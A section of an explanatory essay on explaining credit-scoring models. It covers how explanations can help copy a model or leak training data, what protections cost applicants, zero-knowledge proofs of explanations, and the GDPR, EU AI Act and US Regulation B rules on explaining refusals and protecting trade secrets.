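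LIME explanations also contain the edges of value bands, which are more useful to a copier. By default, LIME divides each continuous feature into four bands and reports which band the case falls in, for instance an income between $30,000 and $45,000. Using the band edges to choose new cases raised the copy's fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points. But the edges are quartiles of the data given to LIME, so they don't depend on the model. A copier with similar data can calculate them without the explanations, and in the 12 combinations of dataset and model where the service's edges had clearly helped, the copier's worked as well.

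The table shows the average fidelity of copies made with the same maximum number of queries.

| How the copier chose new cases | Used explanations | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no band edges | No | 68.8% |
| LIME's ranking only | Yes | 69.6% |
| LIME's ranking and band edges | Yes | 76.3% |
| Random features and the copier's own band edges | No | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | No | 80.1% |

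CUTPURSE, a new method, combines the copier's own band edges with a better search for informative cases. Its higher fidelity shows that a better search can matter more than access to explanations. But it did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets without continuous features, where band edges have no real meaning.

These findings reduce the concern about LIME and SHAP but don't remove it. The copier had some data of the right kind, received a probability with each answer and knew what type of model to build. When he had data on only 35% to 40% of the possible classes, using the service's band edges gave him 5.4 points more than using his own. Magara and colleagues tested only one use of the rankings, and a ranking discards most of what an attribution contains, including the numbers needed to derive the two equations from the refused applicant's SHAP values and to recover an additive model's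 weights.

### Three different secrets

When a provider calls its model secret, it may mean the model's decision rule, design or training data. An explanation can disclose one of these without disclosing the others.

The *decision rule* is what the model does with each application, and anyone who copies the model with perfect fidelity obtains it. The *design* is how the provider built the model and how the model computes its answers. Someone who knows all four scores in the invented lender's table still can't tell whether they come from a series of lookups or a formula. The copies that Khouna and colleagues build give the same answers as the original but may have different parameters or even be a different type of model. A competitor with such a copy wouldn't know how the provider chose its features or cleaned its data, but might not need that information.

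Explanations can also reveal information about the *training data*, which concerns other people. LIME's band edges reveal a little about the data as a whole, and explanations can help someone find out whether a particular person's record was in it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test on HELOC that used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. The test correctly identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly identifying 1% of those who weren't. In several tests on other datasets, the same approach was hardly better than guessing.

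An explanation can also reveal information about the person who receives it. In the earlier example, the model adds two points for each year in a job, and the average applicant has five years. If an applicant's letter lists a contribution of +6 for her time in the job, anyone who sees it and knows the model can work out that she has been there for eight years. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi prove the general result for linear regression with exact Shapley values. An applicant who posts her explanation online to ask for advice may disclose more about herself than she intended.

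A measure that protects one secret may not protect another. Differential privacy, for example, adds a controlled amount of randomness during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. This protects the people whose records are in the training data, but a competitor can still copy the model's decisions.

### What protection costs the recipient

The simplest way to protect a model is to disclose less about it. If the lender tells the refused applicant only to clear her other loan, four rules remain possible instead of one. But she doesn't learn that savings would also work, or that doing both would fail, which is the warning she most needs.

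Leaving out detail doesn't always stop copiers. When Magara and colleagues removed the band edges from LIME explanations, the fidelity of AUTOLYCUS copies of one logistic regression fell from 80.4% to 39.5%. But a copier who calculated his own edges reached 82.3% without any explanations. Removing the edges would have given the provider almost no protection against such a copier, and an honest recipient would have lost the income range to which her explanation applied. Milli and colleagues likewise found that averaging gradients over slightly altered versions of an image made practically no difference to copying.

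Adding noise has had mixed results. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, small changes to image explanations changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, Ezzeddine and colleagues applied differential privacy to the program that produces counterfactuals. This lowered the copies' fidelity towards the level copiers reached without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness.

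Noise is a particular problem for counterfactuals because each one tells a specific person what would change the decision. If a bank requires a balance of $14,000 and noise changes the advice to $13,500, the applicant may save for a year and be refused again. The bank could check each altered counterfactual and send only those that still work, but it would then tell many applicants to save more than the model requires.

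A limit on the number of explanations hardly affects an ordinary applicant, who usually needs only one. It restricts a supervisor more, or an applicant who wants to try out changes in a simulator. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copier who needs few queries can look like a normal user or spread his requests over many identities. This makes a limit much weaker for an online service that answers anyone. It matters less for a lender that explains only real applications, because 1,000 queries would require 1,000 loan applications, each with a name and documents. A lender that adds a public simulator loses most of that protection, so it has more reason to limit use of the simulator than the explanations in its letters to applicants.

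### Summaries of a language model's reasoning

Some providers of language models withhold the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or show only a summary. Someone copying the model could use the full text to train a second model to imitate the steps as well as the answers. A summary gives them less to imitate, but they can still ask the model to explain its answers and train on those explanations.

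There is little evidence on how much this protects a model. Oksuz and colleagues found that research on attacks through explanations focuses on tabular data and images, with much less on language models. The results for image classifiers suggest that imitating explanations as well as answers can help an attacker copy a model, but saliency maps are too different from pages of written reasoning for the figures to apply to language models.

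A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, such as an applicant's religion, and a summary of that reasoning may leave out more. A loan officer who sees only the summary can't tell whether a missing factor was also missing from the original reasoning.

### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Secrecy also makes it easier for a provider to cheat. A lender could make its decisions with one model and calculate its explanations with another, and an applicant who can see neither would never know. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, address this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about secret data without disclosing the data. Their system works as follows:

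1. Before it takes applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without showing them.
2. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof without access to the weights.

LIME's results vary with the random cases it generates, so a dishonest lender could rerun LIME until it got an explanation it liked. ExpProof prevents this by having the lender and the applicant each contribute to the random numbers.

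In tests on three datasets about income and credit, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for a neural network, and the applicant needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. That is fast enough for a loan decision, but the models were small. The networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, whereas a real credit model may have hundreds of trees. Rounding the networks' weights to suit the cryptography reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

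The proof discloses nothing about the weights beyond what the prediction and explanation already disclose. It doesn't make the explanation any less revealing, so someone trying to copy the model could still collect explanations and learn from them. But it serves the applicant better than the other protections, because she gets the whole explanation and a way to check where it came from.

ExpProof can't show whether a model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions and produce harmless-looking explanations. The lender could then commit to that model and correctly prove that every misleading explanation came from it. Ruling this out would require a further proof of how the lender trained the model. Other researchers are developing such proofs, but ExpProof does not include one.

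## What the law requires to be explained and what may stay secret

A lender that keeps its model secret may still have a legal duty to explain what the model did. In the EU, that duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, more recently, the AI Act. American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. None of these laws mentions SHAP, counterfactuals or surrogates, so a lender has to work out whether an explanation from one of these techniques meets the legal requirement.

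### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A phone company refused an Austrian woman, called "CK" in the court papers, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

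The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019. D&B had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't help her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The city thought D&B had told her enough, although D&B had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to decide exactly what D&B must hand over.

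That court also had reason to think that D&B had explained the wrong assessment. The information D&B sent CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. If D&B used one calculation for the phone company and described another to CK, its explanation was unfaithful, however clearly it was written.

The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. He listed four things:

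- the personal data that D&B had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages.

He added that D&B should give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required that much disclosure.

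### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble.

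On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 nevertheless contains such a right, which entitles CK to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The Court took "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, where the English version has "logic". In practice, she must be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how D&B used them. A company must explain its calculation even if the calculation is complicated.

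The phrase "actually applied" is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The Court held that if the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one D&B described to CK, the agency must explain the difference and how it obtained the result that led to the refusal.

The CJEU ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cited official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. The second item on the expert's list is therefore not sufficient and probably not necessary.

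The Court told the Vienna court that it "could" find an account of how different data would have changed the result transparent and intelligible enough for profiling like D&B's. This allows a national court to accept a counterfactual, but doesn't establish that one always suffices. The Court's wording, "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result, also leaves open whether a company may describe just one variation or must describe more.

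The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The CJEU did not require this. She can check her own data and demand the credit profile that D&B produced for the phone company, but she can't demand the means to test whether the explanation matches the model. But the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain from a company all the information it needs for its work.

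The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the Vienna court still had to decide what D&B should disclose to CK. As the CJEU notes, its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### What the invented lender could send its applicant

Suppose the refused applicant asks the invented lender for an explanation under Article 15. She has the same right to one as CK, because the lender turns down everyone who scores below 0.5 and no person looks at the file.

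The loan-only rule, "we approve people without another loan", would probably fail, because it leaves out savings and so isn't the procedure the lender applied. Any surrogate has this problem to some extent, because it is a separate model from the one that made the decision. A lender whose surrogate matched nearly every decision could still argue that it conveys the principles of the original, and the judgment doesn't rule this out.

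SHAP is harder to judge. The lender could truthfully write that it used two facts about her, her savings and her other loan, and that her score was 0.305 below the average, all of which SHAP attributes to the other loan. She would know which data the lender used and have a number for each, so the letter might well satisfy the Court's wording. But she would probably conclude that savings couldn't help her, when they would have got her approved.

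Counterfactuals come closest to what the Court described. "We would have approved you if you had savings" shows her how a variation in her data would have changed the result. On its own, it leaves out that the lender also used her other loan, so it may not meet the requirement that she understand which of her data went into the decision. A letter that also included the counterfactual about the loan would meet it.

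Even with that letter, she could be refused again if she makes both changes. The judgment doesn't clearly require a warning about this. She would have a good argument that without one she doesn't know the "extent" to which a change in her data matters, but no national court is bound to accept it.

For this lender, the best explanation may be the four-row table itself. It is short, anyone can read it, and it shows exactly how the lender treats each application. But the table is also the entire model, so disclosing it would reveal any part the lender wants to keep secret.

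### Who decides what stays secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that people in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A credit model could easily qualify. Under the GDPR's preamble, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information.

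Austrian law denied access as a rule whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion, because the conflicting rights must be weighed in each case and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must therefore show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's rights and decides whether she may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies if the explanation would contain other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

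An agency can still claim trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ, but it can no longer decide whether the claim succeeds.

Partial disclosure would work for the invented lender. A court could order it to tell the applicant how it would have decided if she had savings, no other loan, or both, but let it withhold the scores, the repayment records and the number of customers in each group. She would then know everything she needs to plan her next application. Because the model is so small, the order would still reveal its whole decision rule, but a similar order would reveal little of a real bank's rule.

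Deciding case by case is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and her case still had to return to the court in Vienna. Later applicants should have an easier time because the principle is settled. But the procedure won't much help an applicant who needs a loan this year if a regulator has to examine the credit model before she receives an explanation. A lender that wants to discourage requests could also cause this delay by claiming that its model is a trade secret.

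### From the provider to the deployer to the affected person

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, which leaves a gap when a loan officer considers the score and makes her own decision. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this gap by treating a score as the decision when it plays a determining role, but a lender whose officers often depart from the score could still fall outside Article 22.

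Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

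Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage. A model that helps a doctor diagnose heart disease may be high-risk only because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover such systems. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation that a heart patient lacks.

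Suppose a loan officer at the invented lender sees the refused applicant's score of 0.4 and turns her down. An explanation of the model's role would have to include how the officer used the score, for instance that she rarely approves anyone below 0.5. No attribution or surrogate contains that information. For the "main elements", the lender could rely on SHAP, with all applicants as the baseline, to name the other loan and leave out savings. This would arguably satisfy the wording but mislead the applicant. Counting any feature that could have reversed the decision as a main element would make more sense, but Article 86 doesn't define the term.

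Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy and known limits. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. That qualifier makes it doubtful that a provider has to build an explanation tool at all. An explanation card of the kind Günther and colleagues propose would be a good way to comply, but Article 13 doesn't require a card or any other particular method.

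Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly, but it matters to her because a lender that bought its model can explain only what the provider has told it.

The two duties now apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

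| Duty | Owed by | Owed to | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Provider | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Provider | Deployer | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

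The amendment doesn't appear to have postponed Article 86. The timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets 2 August 2026 as the general application date, with exceptions that cover Article 13 but not Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also explains that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates.

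A lender could still argue that Article 86 has no effect yet, because the amendment did postpone Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. On this argument, no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and nobody can invoke a right that depends on that status before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that lawmakers who wanted to postpone the right would have included it among the exceptions. Both readings are plausible. If the applicant is right, deployers must provide explanations for sixteen months before providers have to give them the information they need to write them.

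The amendment does not change Article 22 of the GDPR, since it covers only the AI Act and EU rules on aviation and machinery. The European Commission separately proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, so that a company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change would affect when a lender may automate a decision, but not what it has to explain afterwards.

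### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a model made the decision. As Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, the lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.

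The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones, and they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). This requirement resembles the CJEU's "actually applied", but it covers only the factors, not the procedure. A lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so the tautological explanation "we refused you because you scored 0.4" would be unlawful.

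A surrogate could easily break this requirement by relying on a feature that the lender's model doesn't have, such as the applicant's address. A notice giving her address as the reason would be false. The loan-only rule would meet the requirement, because the lender did score her other loan.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose among methods for selecting the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The commentary assumes a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. The invented lender's features interact and have no separate points, so the lender would have to use something like SHAP shares instead.

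| Comparison group | Share of savings | Share of other loan | Reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 0.000 | −0.305 | Another loan |
| Approved applicants closest to the threshold | −0.2 | 0 | Savings |

The lender could defend either notice by analogy with the scorecard methods, although the two give different reasons for the same refusal. Each would leave out a change that could have got her the loan. A notice that listed both features would be more useful and still short enough, since the commentary only discourages lists of more than four reasons.

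A lawful notice can mislead another of the lender's applicants even more. Cohen notes that a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hasn't lived somewhere long enough. The applicant with savings, no other loan and a score of 0.3 could likewise receive a notice consisting of the single word "savings", because nearly all of his shortfall comes from his savings. He would almost certainly think he hadn't saved enough, but the lender would have approved him if he had no savings.

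### The withdrawn guidance on AI models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, confirmed in 2022 guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) allowed lenders to rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender whose model rejected an applicant for an unusual reason could not tick the closest reason on the list instead.

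Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The agency argued that much of its guidance imposed burdens that only formal rules should impose, that it was reducing its enforcement, and that nobody had good grounds for relying on non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the *Withdrawn Guidance* list on its website includes both circulars.

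Withdrawing the guidance doesn't change what a lender must tell the applicant, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. Diane Thompson of NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, said that companies that break the law still risk private lawsuits, and that consumers' lawyers can still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. The withdrawal does change how likely the federal agency is to act if a lender gives the wrong reason.

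The agency may since have restored much of what it withdrew. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, holds lenders fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning. A trade magazine's report is not enough to confirm this, so a lender should look for the circular itself before relying on it.

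Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the amendments remove all references to disparate impact, the form of discrimination in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. The firm doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the changes, but the reasons may now be less useful to some applicants. Someone whose notice cited a feature that mostly disadvantages her ethnic group could once have used it to support a disparate impact claim. The CFPB no longer recognises such claims under ECOA, though courts may disagree.

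ECOA binds only creditors, so job applicants depend on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. As the CFPB noted in its 2023 circular, that act requires a notice from anyone, including an employer, who turns a person down because of information in a consumer report. The plaintiffs who sued Eightfold therefore have to show that its rankings count as consumer reports. The CFPB withdrew its 2024 guidance on algorithmic scores in hiring on the same day.

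### Should a post-hoc explanation count as compliance?

One argument for accepting post-hoc explanations is that a lender with a complex model can offer little else. Under the CJEU's judgment, it can't simply send the formula or plead that the model is too complicated. Any short statement will leave something out, but one based on a program that tests the model on altered cases is less arbitrary than an employee's guess. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals partly to serve the GDPR's aims without disclosing the model's inner workings, and the Court's remark about varying the applicant's data comes close to their proposal. American lenders have a similar argument for SHAP, because the commentary on Regulation B has long let them pick reasons by comparing an applicant with an average.

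The CJEU tied the explanation to the applicant's right to contest the decision, so the lender writes the document that the applicant would use against it. Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations unsuitable for this situation because the lender can pick whichever method and settings produce the most convenient answer. The laws do little to prevent this. None of them prescribes a baseline, and the American commentary expressly allows two. It is also unclear whether a compliant explanation helps people contest a decision. In the British experiment with invented credit applications, people who saw the exact rule behind a decision were worse at noticing that the rule was bad.

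These objections are serious for attributions and surrogates but weaker for counterfactuals, since an authority can check a counterfactual by running the model once. A lender can still choose which true counterfactuals to send. Regulators could limit that choice without banning any technique by requiring lenders to list every feature the model used, test combinations of the changes they suggest, and state the baseline of any attribution. Lenders would also have to keep the version of the model that made each decision so that an authority could check the explanation against it.

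Rudin would prefer lenders to use readable models, and the CJEU's judgment gives them a practical reason to do so. A bank with a short scorecard can describe the procedure it applied by sending the applicant her points. But each letter would also reveal part of the scorecard, so the banks that can explain their decisions most accurately may also have the most reason to claim a trade secret.
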